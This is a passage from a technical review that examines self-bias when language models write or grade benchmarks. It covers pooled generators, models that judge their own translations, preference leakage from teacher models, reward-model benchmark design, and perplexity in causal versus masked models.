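| With shared attributes | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| With cross-paraphrasing | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| With label calibration | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| With all three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
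| All three, pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, pooled by weight | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Equal pooling accounts for 74% of the total fall in mathematics, 56% in language understanding and 72% in commonsense reasoning. The weights account for another 7% to 12%. Pooling came after the other steps, so the shares might differ if the steps were in another order, but the gap between pooling and the weights is wide.

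Much of the improvement is dilution. If seven generators contribute equally, each writes a seventh of the questions, so a self-bias of 0.100 on those questions shrinks to about 0.014 on the whole test. With three generators it shrinks to 0.033. When Yuan and colleagues varied the number of generators, the self-bias under equal pooling was 0.031 with three and 0.008 with seven, slightly lower than dilution alone would produce. The measure may explain the rest. It compares each model with an average that includes other generators, so when one generator gains on its own questions, the others fall below their expected standing on those questions. The correlation with human-written tests is better evidence that pooling helps, because pooling doesn't raise it by arithmetic alone. In mathematics, the correlation rose from 0.837 to 0.922 with equal pooling, although the test had no more questions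 than before.

Pooling still leaves wrong labels in the test. o3-mini judged 87.7% of labels correct before pooling and 89.2% afterwards, so it still judged about one in nine wrong. After pooling, the mistakes came from several models, and no single model gained from all of them.

Wrong labels were supposedly the main cause of self-bias, yet in mathematics label calibration reduced it by only 8%, less than the 11% from cross-paraphrasing. The small number of corrected labels may also explain this result. In language understanding, label calibration had the larger effect, as expected, reducing self-bias by 27% compared with 5% for cross-paraphrasing.

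### Claude on GPT-4 Turbo's tests

Li and colleagues had considered the same risk in AutoBencher. GPT-4 Turbo wrote their questions, which might have given OpenAI's models an advantage, but Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3 models often did best. The overall ranking, from best to worst, was Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A generator can come second on its own test and still have self-bias, if it would have trailed further behind on a fair one. The published scores allow a rough check:

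| | History | Economics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, AutoBencher | 53% | 62% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus, AutoBencher | 51% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, AutoBencher | 42% | 67% | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU | 93% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Opus, MMLU | 93% | 88% | 81% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MMLU | 88% | 78% | 71% |

On the MMLU subjects, Opus leads GPT-4 Turbo by an average of five points. On AutoBencher's tests, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, the two are level, as we would expect if GPT-4 Turbo had some self-bias. But GPT-4 Turbo's average lead over Sonnet is slightly smaller on its own tests than on MMLU. Both comparisons are weak evidence. AutoBencher looks for topics on which models rank differently from existing tests, so shifts are likely even without bias. The history and economics scores also move in steps of about 2.4 points, which suggests that each test has little more than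 40 questions and that a two-point lead amounts to a single question.

Li and colleagues have better evidence. They had crowdworkers write roughly 50 questions on each of the topics that AutoBencher had found. On these questions, GPT-4 Turbo ranked second in history and first in economics and science. On its own questions about the same topics, it ranked first in history, fourth in economics and level with the two Claude models in science. These small tests suggest that GPT-4 Turbo gained no advantage from writing the questions itself. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the economics questions instead, the GPT and Claude families stayed in the same order.

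AutoBencher's design may explain this. Its answers came from Wikipedia articles and Python code, not from GPT-4 Turbo's memory, and human checkers found errors in about 5% of them. The models taking the test, including GPT-4 Turbo, had neither the articles nor the code. When Li and colleagues had the generator write from memory, without the articles, its questions were too easy for nearly every model. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both got essentially all of them right, and the median model scored 95%.

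The topic search may also have worked against OpenAI's models, because it looked for subjects that were hard for three models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. But GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers, which can add its own bias, as it does in some translation tests.

### Does the effect depend on model size?

Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, concluded that smaller models are biased towards data they generated and larger ones are not. They compared a larger and a smaller model from each of three families on six datasets. The tasks were recognising what a user wants, finding names in a text, and judging how similar two sentences are.

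Their measure, the *bias factor*, needs no human-written test. It is a model's lead over the average model on the test it wrote, minus its average lead on the tests that other models wrote. If a model scores 10 percentage points above average on its own test and 6 above average on the others, its bias factor is 0.04.

| Generator | Mean bias factor | Lowest of six datasets | Highest of six datasets |
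|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.033 | −0.020 | +0.113 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.020 | −0.055 | +0.137 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.016 | −0.074 | +0.012 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.035 | −0.102 | +0.009 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | +0.016 | −0.012 | +0.058 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +0.062 | +0.004 | +0.223 |

These means come from the six published values for each model. The paper lists −0.095 as the average for Llama 3 70B, but that is the sum of the six values.

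Only the Mixtral family fits the conclusion about size. The smaller Llama model did worse on its own data than the larger one, and GPT-4o had a higher bias factor than GPT-4o mini, as Maheshwari and colleagues acknowledge. The Mixtral result comes mainly from one dataset of tweets, where the smaller model's bias factor was 0.223. Without that dataset, the mean bias factor is 0.030 for the smaller model and 0.022 for the larger. Each test had 200 examples, so a score near 80% on a single dataset has a standard error of almost three points. Three of the six averages in the table are smaller than that. The data therefore give little reason to think that using a large generator avoids this bias.

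Maheshwari and colleagues also suggest that bias is lower on easier tasks, but there are large exceptions here too. Both GPT models had their highest bias factors on ATIS, a set of airline queries that belongs to the easiest of the three tasks. ATIS has 17 categories, compared with 7 in the other dataset for that task. Perhaps some of the 17 overlap, and a model sorts ambiguous queries in its own way both when it writes the test and when it takes it.

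### What could reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement comes from different units. GPT-4o's bias factor of 0.033 means 3.3 points. SILENCER's 0.058 for language understanding means about 3.5 points if the average score is 60%. The mathematics result is still larger, at about six points on the same assumption.

The source of the answer key probably explains more. In SILENCER's baseline tests, the generator supplied the answers itself, and wrong labels were the main cause of self-bias. AttrPrompt, which lacks label checks like BenchMaker's, produced more self-bias than BenchMaker in mathematics (0.143 versus 0.121) and language understanding (0.115 versus 0.080), and about the same in commonsense reasoning. If wrong labels are the main cause, self-bias should be small when something outside the model determines the answer, as in AutoBencher.

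Two programming benchmarks fit this explanation. For *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 wrote 1,800 tasks in which a model must complete a piece of code. The completed code is scored by running it against hidden checks. The same three models wrote those checks, but their own solutions had to pass them, and two people reviewed each task. The researchers then modelled whether each of nine systems passed each task, allowing for the system's strength, the model that wrote the task, the programming language, the task type and the answer length. Whether the system came from the same company as the model that wrote the task made no statistically significant difference.

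*UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used o4-mini to write programming problems. The researchers computed the answers for small inputs with a slow but simple program and kept only the faster solutions that agreed with it. For large inputs, they chose answers by a vote among the remaining solutions' outputs. They report that the ranking of models stayed consistent when they changed which model wrote the problems, but a model could score slightly higher on its own problems without changing the ranking.

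Studies also differ in which models they test. SILENCER tests generators on their own questions, while Kumarappan and colleagues tested only newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on tasks written by older ones. This matters because a wrong label helps a model that makes the same mistake, and a successor may no longer make it. An experiment with 2026 models in *RankJudge* (2026) also suggests that the effect is narrow, since changing the generator mostly affected the two generators' own ranks. Even generators do not always have an advantage. In *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models handle clashing social roles, GPT-4.1 did no better on its own scenarios than expected from its results on a version written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

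Some reports of family bias, or of its absence, lack a fair comparison. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) describes a "Bias Index", which is the average accuracy of models from the generator's family minus that of all other models on the same test. It was −0.53 for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini and 2.00 for Claude. But a family of strong models would have a positive index on any test, whoever wrote it, and a weak family could have a negative index despite real self-bias. *MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's motives, makes a better comparison. Models from the generators' families scored 5.88 points higher than the rest overall, but their lead was no larger on the model-generated tasks than on the comparison tasks, so they were probably just stronger models.

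A direct test of the label explanation would keep the generator and its questions the same and change only the source of the answers. Cross-paraphrasing and pooling do not isolate the effect of the answer source, and AutoBencher and BenchMaker differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to do so. Some benchmark builders already take answers from a source other than the question generator. In *SOMA* (2026), a test about videos of people's movements, Gemini 2.5 Flash fills in fixed question templates, while the correct and wrong answers come from existing annotations of the videos. Gemini is also one of four models that try the questions without the video, and the builders delete any question that Gemini and at least one of the others get right.

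## What happens when a model also grades the answers?

Wrong labels seem to cause most self-bias on tests with an answer key. Translation and essay tests have no key, so if the model that wrote the test also grades the answers, the scores depend on its own preferences instead.

### Three models that graded their own tests

In an experiment published in September 2025 and revised in 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, all from the first half of 2025, each produced a complete translation benchmark. Each model wrote 200 texts for each translation direction, following instructions that randomly varied the topic, style and length. All three models translated the texts, and the model that had written them graded every translation from 1 to 6 on accuracy, grammar, fluency and similar criteria. The main languages were Bemba, from Zambia, and Aymara, from the Andes. Generated benchmarks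 would be most useful for languages like these, because there is too little data to build good ones by hand.

The researchers converted the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best, and compared each model's ranking of itself with its peers' ranking of it:

self-bias = rank a model gives itself − average rank the other models give it

A negative value means that the model ranks itself higher than its peers do. (In SILENCER the sign is the other way round.) These were the average ranks for translation from Bemba into English:

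| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.17 |

Claude has an average rank of 1.17 on its own test, and 1.64 and 1.93 on the other two. Its self-bias is therefore

1.17 − (1.64 + 1.93)/2 = 1.17 − 1.785 = −0.615

The ranks in the table are averages over repeated resampling of the texts, so the result differs slightly from the published −0.617. The same calculation gives about −0.61 for Gemini and −0.20 for GPT-4.1.

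Each model ranked itself first. In every column, the 95% confidence interval for the model's own rank does not overlap the intervals for the other two. Gemini and GPT-4.1 both ranked Claude last, so Claude looks like the best or the worst of the three translators depending on the benchmark.

### Writing the test and grading it

The researchers also measured the two roles separately. To measure grading alone, they used texts from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark written by people. The table shows self-bias for translation into English.

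| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

A separate breakdown by direction gives −0.174 for Gemini's writing instead of −0.124, with the other two figures unchanged.

All three models had more self-bias when they wrote the test and graded the answers than when they only wrote the test. The researchers conclude that the two sources of bias amplify each other, but this is clearly true only of Claude. Gemini and GPT-4.1 had less self-bias when they did both than when they graded human-written texts. Averaged over the three models, self-bias was −0.152 for writing, −0.349 for grading and −0.368 for both, so writing seems to add little once a model is grading itself. The researchers warn that the grading-only figures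 come from different texts and are not directly comparable. Still, the gap between writing and grading is wide enough to suggest that a benchmark builder would reduce self-bias more by changing the grader than by changing the writer.

### Repetitive texts in unfamiliar languages

The proposed explanation for why a model would translate its own texts better than its peers do is that a model with a weak grasp of Aymara keeps using the words and constructions it knows, which are also the ones it can translate.

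One measure of repetition is the *type-token ratio*, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. In Bemba and Aymara, all three models had lower ratios than human writers, and each model had its own typical range. The researchers counted a text as degenerate if it repeated some sequence of four words at least ten times. This was true of 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's.

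One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats the word "lurawinak" dozens of times. When Gemini translated it, the repetition disappeared and the text ended in an ordinary English sentence. The researchers suggest that a model is better at recognising and repairing its own characteristic flaws. Going by the published percentages, Gemini repaired 12 of its 89 degenerate texts, compared with 8 for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Claude. But a difference of four to seven texts out of 400 is too small to explain much of Gemini's self-bias.

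The results for the three models also fit this explanation only partly. Claude wrote no degenerate texts and had the least self-bias from writing, as the explanation predicts. But GPT-4.1 had more of this bias than Gemini, even though far fewer of its texts were degenerate.

A better test is to vary the repetition within one model's texts. The researchers compared the texts using chrF, a score for how many short character sequences two texts share, and picked the 50 texts most like the model's other texts, the 50 least like them, and 50 at random. The model that wrote the texts also graded the translations.

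| Texts used | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most repetitive | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| 50 at random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| 50 most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

Self-bias was significantly lower on the most varied texts than on the most repetitive ones for Gemini and Claude, but not for GPT-4.1. This supports the idea that repetition contributes to self-bias. Diversity filtering looks weaker as a remedy, because an unfiltered benchmark would resemble the random sample, not the most repetitive texts. Compared with that sample, choosing varied texts reduced self-bias by 27% for Gemini and 3% for Claude, and slightly increased it for GPT-4.1. This version of the filter also discards three-quarters of the texts.

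### When the source text is English

Self-bias nearly vanished when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. The six values ranged from −0.145 to +0.138, and four were positive, meaning the model ranked itself lower than its peers did. The researchers attribute the near-absence of self-bias to the models' better English. The models' English texts had similar type-token ratios, and Claude's texts were about as similar to Gemini's as to one another.

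That can't be the whole reason, because the bias from grading also shrank with human-written texts, where the models' own writing plays no part. It went from −0.302 to −0.110 for Gemini, from about −0.4 to slightly above zero for GPT-4.1, and from about −0.3 to slightly above zero for Claude. Whether the model is grading translations into English or into Bemba and Aymara must also matter. Perhaps a model has more distinctive habits in English for the grader to favour, or perhaps it cannot judge Bemba well enough to have a consistent preference.

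The bias does not always disappear in English either. When the researchers repeated the experiment with open-ended questions like those people ask chatbots, GPT-4.1 still had a self-bias of −0.205 on English prompts.

In Chinese-to-English translation, which all three models do well, almost every grade was close to the maximum of 6. Each model still gave itself the highest average grade, but its lead over the next model was only 0.001 for GPT-4.1, 0.002 for Gemini and 0.049 for Claude. It is hard to tell from such small gaps whether the bias was weaker or just had no room to appear.

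The three models' rankings agreed much more for systems other than themselves. On the Bemba tests, all three ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third. A generated benchmark with a model judge may therefore be good enough for comparing smaller open models, even if it is unreliable for comparing the judge with its rivals. However, this evidence comes from only three judges and three systems that were far apart in quality.

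### Self-preference or poor judgement?

The definition of self-bias treats the peers' ranking as correct. If Claude is the best translator of the three but the other two don't rank it first, Claude will appear biased even though its own ranking is accurate. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) raises the more general possibility that stronger model judges prefer their own answers because those answers are better.

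A judge can also pick its own bad answer because it cannot tell good from bad. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and measured how much probability the judge gave to its own answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and measured again. The difference is the part that depends on who wrote the answer:

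effect = P(judge picks its own bad answer) − P(judge picks another model's bad answer)

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave its own inferior German–English translations an average probability of 42.4%, but only 3.1 points of apparent self-preference remained after the control. Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the judge's own answer was absent.

The rest varied by model and task. On MMLU questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points and Qwen 2.5 72B by 19.3. On news summaries, by contrast, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. GPT-5 labelled the inferior summaries in that test, so the result also depends on GPT-5's preferences.

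The translation experiment had no such control, but its published ranks allow a rough estimate of how much poor judgement could explain. The ranks Claude gave average 1.47, while its peers gave Claude an average rank of 1.785. If Claude could not distinguish the translations and assigned the same ranks randomly, it would give itself about 1.47, and its self-bias would be 1.47 − 1.785 = −0.315, about half of the measured −0.615. The other half needs a different explanation, because Claude ranked itself much better than the average rank it gave. It may have preferred its own style, or it may really have translated its own texts better. For GPT-4.1, whose peers gave it an average rank of 1.375, random judgement would have worked slightly against it.

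### Systems that learned from the judge

A judge that is not among the systems under test seems an obvious way to avoid self-bias. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) relies on a version of this argument. The benchmark tests *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers that score well. Each item has a prompt, a good answer and a bad one, and the reward model passes if it scores the good one higher. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. One pair about Schrödinger's cat differs by a single word, with the good answer naming quantum superposition and the bad one naming quantum entanglement.

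Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model built on GPT-4o might favour GPT-4o's style. They say that none of the nearly 40 reward models they tested is built on GPT-4o, so the results do not directly reflect such a bias. They also note that researchers commonly use GPT-4 models to build benchmarks, and they plan to add answers from other models.

The reply assumes that a model can acquire another model's preferences only if it is built on that model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested a looser connection. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a stronger "teacher". If the teacher later judges the student, it may favour patterns that the student learned from it.

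Li and colleagues had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of each of two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers. They started from versions of the students that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training might have included another model's answers. Students of different teachers then answered the questions in two chatbot benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the teachers judged which student's answer was better.

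In one comparison on AlpacaEval, Mistral trained by GPT-4o faced Mistral trained by Gemini:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge chose its own student as the winner. To turn this into a single number, the researchers averaged each student's two win rates and calculated how far its win rate with its own teacher exceeded that average. GPT-4o's student averages 45.95%, and Gemini's 54.05%. The *preference leakage score* is

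½ × [(55.1 − 45.95)/45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05)/54.05] = ½ × (0.199 + 0.169) = 18.4%

When a contest is fairly even, the score is close to how many percentage points a student's win rate shifts when the judge changes, here 18.3.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
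| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These scores are averages over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. The two win rates in each row of the AlpacaEval example add up to 100%, so if Gemini alone favoured its student, both halves of the score would still rise. A score near zero is also ambiguous, because GPT-4o and Llama could agree while sharing a bias.

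To find out which judges were biased, the researchers had three people compare the students' answers to 100 of the questions. Compared with the human majority, Gemini favoured its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. This makes it less likely that Gemini alone caused the effect, though 100 questions per comparison is a small sample.

### What passes from teacher to student

The judges did not seem to recognise their students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked them which answers came from a student of theirs, they did about as well as guessing, or worse. A BERT classifier trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers do carry traces of the teacher.

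Some of those traces were in the answers' style, formatting and wording. The researchers had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style, formatting or wording while keeping the content. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after removing style, 9.8% after removing formatting and 11.2% after removing wording. For the Llama and Gemini pair, removing style or formatting lowered it from 18.8% to about 14.5%, and removing wording hardly changed it. A model's phrasing had little effect on its score when answers were graded against a key, so these habits seem to matter more when a model grades them. Mathematics questions, which have definite answers, also showed the least leakage.

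How the student learned made a large difference. With the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues compared several situations:

| Connection between teacher, student and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Student trained on the judge's answers | 23.6% |
| Judge is a related model from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Judge is an older relative, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |
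| Student trained on the judge's choices between pairs of answers | 5.2% |
| Student only shown four of the judge's answers as examples | −2.7% |

The effect also grew as the teacher's answers made up more of the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a judge and a system are connected in this way.

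The evidence from public leaderboards is thin. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. Three versions of Vicuna, an open model trained on the output of OpenAI's models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. The judge ranked one place higher. Many other differences between the two leaderboards could move a model by about one place.

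On answer pairs that people had already compared, the researchers measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose a related student's answer than wrongly rejected one. Asking the judge in the prompt to be fair did not reduce this gap, which was 17.8 points before the warning and 18.3 after. With paraphrased answers it was 18.7, which suggests that the gains from careful rewriting may not carry over to real leaderboards. Having the judge reason step by step lowered the gap to 15.6, but Roytburg and colleagues found that such reasoning had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased self-preference. The best method lowered the gap to 7.3 by adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples, which many builders of generated benchmarks may not have.

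Another option is to reserve one model family for judging and keep it out of the systems being tested. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which mainly covers language models that judge search results, recommends this but warns that some bias may remain because different models' training data overlap.

### Does RM-Bench's defence hold?

Li and colleagues' results show that a system can be connected to GPT-4o without being built on it. Some reward models in RM-Bench probably have such a connection. For example, one of the top 20 is a version of Tulu 2.5 trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers. The argument in RM-Bench's appendix is therefore too narrow.

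But the leakage scores do not transfer directly to RM-Bench. In Li and colleagues' experiment, student models wrote answers for a judge, whereas the reward models in RM-Bench are themselves the judges. Reward models also learn mostly from choices between answers, and the closest condition in the experiment, training students on the judge's choices, had a leakage score of only 5.2%.

Other work suggests that reward models do favor answers from related models, though the size of this bias is uncertain. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favor answers from the language model they were built on, regardless of their training data. The benchmark therefore draws answers from many different models. *CHARM* (2025) found that several reward models gave unusually high scores to a class of small chatbots, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, that had been tuned on preference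 data. It attributes this to shared training methods or datasets. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), however, every model listed chose its own legal answers less often than the reference labels did.

In most RM-Bench pairs, GPT-4o wrote both the good answer and the bad one, so a reward model's general preference for GPT-4o's style raises both scores and doesn't determine which is higher. This is a better protection than the one the RM-Bench paper offers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) recommends RM-Bench partly for this reason, and contrasts it with the older RewardBench, where GPT-4 chose the better answer for some prompts, which could favour reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. In RM-Bench, people checked the chat answers, unit tests checked the code, and the mathematics was checked against known solutions.

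The protection is weaker in two places. RM-Bench includes comparisons between a short correct answer and a long, heavily formatted wrong one. GPT-4o writes long, formatted answers by default, so a reward model that had learned to score that style highly would do worse on these items, and better when the correct answer was the long one. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model overall, scored 46.6% when style favoured the wrong answer and 89.0% when it favoured the right one. A preference for length and formatting need not come from GPT-4o, since human raters often share it.

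The other weak point is a set of 284 safety items with harmful requests. GPT-4o wrote the good answers (refusals), and an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 wrote the bad ones. A reward model that scores GPT-4o's style highly could pass these items without detecting the harm. The 284 items make up nearly two-thirds of the safety items, and safety counts for a quarter of the overall score. The top reward model scored 95.7% on safety and between 54.5% and 69.5% in the other three areas. That gap may only mean that dangerous instructions are easy to tell from a refusal. Having GPT-4o rewrite the harmful answers in its own style, or having the Llama model write the refusals too, would show whether style plays any part.

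## Does text written by GPT-4 favour causal language models?

Self-bias helps one model or its close relatives. A benchmark written by GPT-4 might also favour causal language models as a class over masked models such as BERT. Switching to a different generator would not remove this advantage, because nearly all the models people use to write benchmarks are causal.

Text written by GPT-4 may favour causal language models in two ways. It may be easier for them to predict than human writing, because another causal model produced it. A generated task may also take the form of a prompt to continue, and causal models are trained to continue text. Either effect may benefit a larger system that includes a causal model, such as a search engine that uses a GPT model to rank its results.

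The evidence so far does not show that generated text favours causal models in particular. Generated text is also more predictable than human writing for masked models, and many search systems built on masked models rank it higher.

### Perplexity and pseudo-perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a causal model predicts a text. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, define it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. For a text of n tokens,

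perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)]

Perplexity equals 1 divided by the nth root of the product of the n token probabilities. In an invented example, a causal model gives the four tokens of "The river froze overnight" the probabilities 0.2, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0001, the fourth root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is 10. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

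A masked model does not predict from left to right, so researchers use *pseudo-perplexity* instead. They hide one token at a time, have the model predict it from all the others, and put the probabilities into the same formula:

| Hidden token | What the masked model sees | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| The | ____ river froze overnight | 0.8 |
| river | The ____ froze overnight | 0.2 |
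| froze | The river ____ overnight | 0.4 |
| overnight | The river froze ____ | 0.4 |

The product is 0.0256, its fourth root is 0.4, and the pseudo-perplexity is 2.5.

The masked model had more clues for every token but the last, so this does not mean that it is better at predicting English than the causal model with its score of 10. The masked model's four probabilities also don't multiply to the probability of the sentence, because each token helps to predict the others.

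Suppose, as an extreme case, that a language's only texts are 100 equally common two-word place names that share no words. A causal model that has learned the language perfectly gives the first word a probability of 1/100 and the second a probability of 1, so its perplexity is 10. A masked model that has also learned it perfectly always predicts the hidden word from the visible one with probability 1, so its pseudo-perplexity is 1.

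A safer method is to compare two texts within one model. *SLING* (Song et al., 2022) tested Chinese grammar with 38,000 pairs of sentences, each with one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable one. Causal models were scored by perplexity and masked models by pseudo-perplexity, and a model passed an item if its score was lower for the acceptable sentence. The share of items passed can then be compared across model types. A Chinese BERT model passed 84.8%, while the far larger GPT-3 passed 74.6%.

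*BiasTestGPT* (Kocielnik, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar comparison to generated text. ChatGPT wrote 7,236 sentences to test masked and causal models for social stereotypes. Each model's result depends on how often it gives the stereotyped sentence in a pair a higher probability than its opposite. If ChatGPT's style makes both sentences more predictable to causal models, most of that advantage cancels out.

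A low perplexity does not guarantee a right answer. Prins and colleagues gave four causal models pairs of prompts that differed only in a few words, and those words should have determined which prompt was correct. They never explained the whole difference in perplexity, and on two grammar tasks they explained at most half of it. A question can therefore be predictable overall even when the part that determines its answer is hard to predict. Most benchmarks don't have pairs like these.

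### Generated text is more predictable to both types

Several studies have compared human-written passages with versions paraphrased by a language model. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured the perplexity of both kinds of passage with two causal models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. The paraphrased passages had lower perplexity than the human-written ones, and with Qwen3 this was true in all 12 text collections.

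Masked models show the same pattern. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured predictability with BERT, a masked model, and describes rewritten passages as having much lower perplexity than the originals. It also varied the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At lower temperatures, the rewriting model used its most likely words more often, and the resulting text was more predictable to BERT.

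So text generated left to right is also predictable to masked models. One likely reason is that generators tend to use common words and constructions, which are easier to predict from either side. Causal models might still benefit more, but these measurements can't show whether they do, because a 20% fall in perplexity is not equivalent to a 20% fall in pseudo-perplexity. In the place-name language, for example, the masked model's pseudo-perplexity is already 1 and cannot fall. Most of the passages also came from Llama 2, not GPT-4.

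### Prompts to continue

The format of a task can favour one type of model, regardless of who wrote the task. The best evidence is in *Seq vs Seq*, for which Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models at six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair has a masked model (an *encoder*) and a causal model (a *decoder*) of the same size, trained on the same data with the same general recipe.

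The masked models were better at classification. On MultiNLI, which tests whether a model can identify how two sentences are related, the masked model with 400 million parameters scored 91.3% and its causal counterpart scored 88.2%. Even the masked model with 150 million parameters beat that causal model, scoring 89.2%. Masked models were also better at retrieval, which means finding passages that answer a query.

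For tasks that ask for a continuation, Weller and colleagues adapted the masked models by adding three mask tokens to the end of the text, filling in the first, and repeating. The causal models did better on average, with especially large leads on HellaSwag, TriviaQA and Social IQA. But the masked models did better on two sets of science questions in the same format. On one of them, ARC, the masked model with 400 million parameters scored 35.6%, compared with 33.6% for the matching causal model.

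The researchers also took masked models and continued training them as causal ones, for up to 50 billion more tokens. At 1 billion parameters, a converted model scored 37.0 on MMLU, compared with 27.0 for a model that had been causal from the start. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, the converted model scored 18.9 and the other scored 32.0. So the causal format does not help equally on every task, even among models that all write from left to right.

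If causal models lead on a GPT-4-written benchmark that asks for continuations, their lead might come from the format rather than from GPT-4's writing. They would then lead by just as much on a human-written benchmark in the same format. Format doesn't depend on whether people or GPT-4 wrote the benchmark, since either can write prompts to continue or classification items.

### GPT-4's queries in a search test

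Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, looked for an advantage in complete search systems. They used the 2023 test from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations in which research groups submit search systems and the organisers score them on the same queries. People wrote 51 of the 82 queries, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older Google model, wrote 13. Both human experts and GPT-4 rated the relevance of the retrieved passages from 0 to 3.

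The generated queries were longer than the human ones and worded differently. "What" made up 7.1% of the words in human queries and 3.8% in generated ones. For "the", the shares were 2.4% and 5.6%. People seem more inclined to type short, direct questions.

GPT-4 was also more lenient than the experts, rating passages about 0.28 points higher on average, mainly because it gave a 1 to many passages that the experts gave a 0. It gave a 3 slightly less often than they did.

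Rahmani and colleagues grouped the systems by whether they used a GPT model, T5, both or neither. They plotted each system's score on the fully human test against its score on a version with generated queries or GPT-4's ratings. Nearly all systems scored higher on the generated versions, and the GPT-based ones often seemed to gain most. The researchers conclude that the test favours systems that share a model with it.

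The plots are weaker evidence about GPT-4's queries than about its ratings. The two judges rated results for the same queries, so their ratings can be compared directly. But GPT-4's 18 queries cover different topics from the 51 human ones, and GPT-based systems may simply be better at the topics of GPT-4's queries.

The four groups also don't separate causal models from masked ones. GPT models are causal, but T5 reads its input in both directions and writes its output from left to right. The group with neither GPT nor T5 includes traditional keyword search and systems built on other language models, possibly masked ones such as BERT. Even if the GPT group had a clear advantage, the text could be favouring OpenAI's models, large models or causal models in general.

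### What the statistical model estimated

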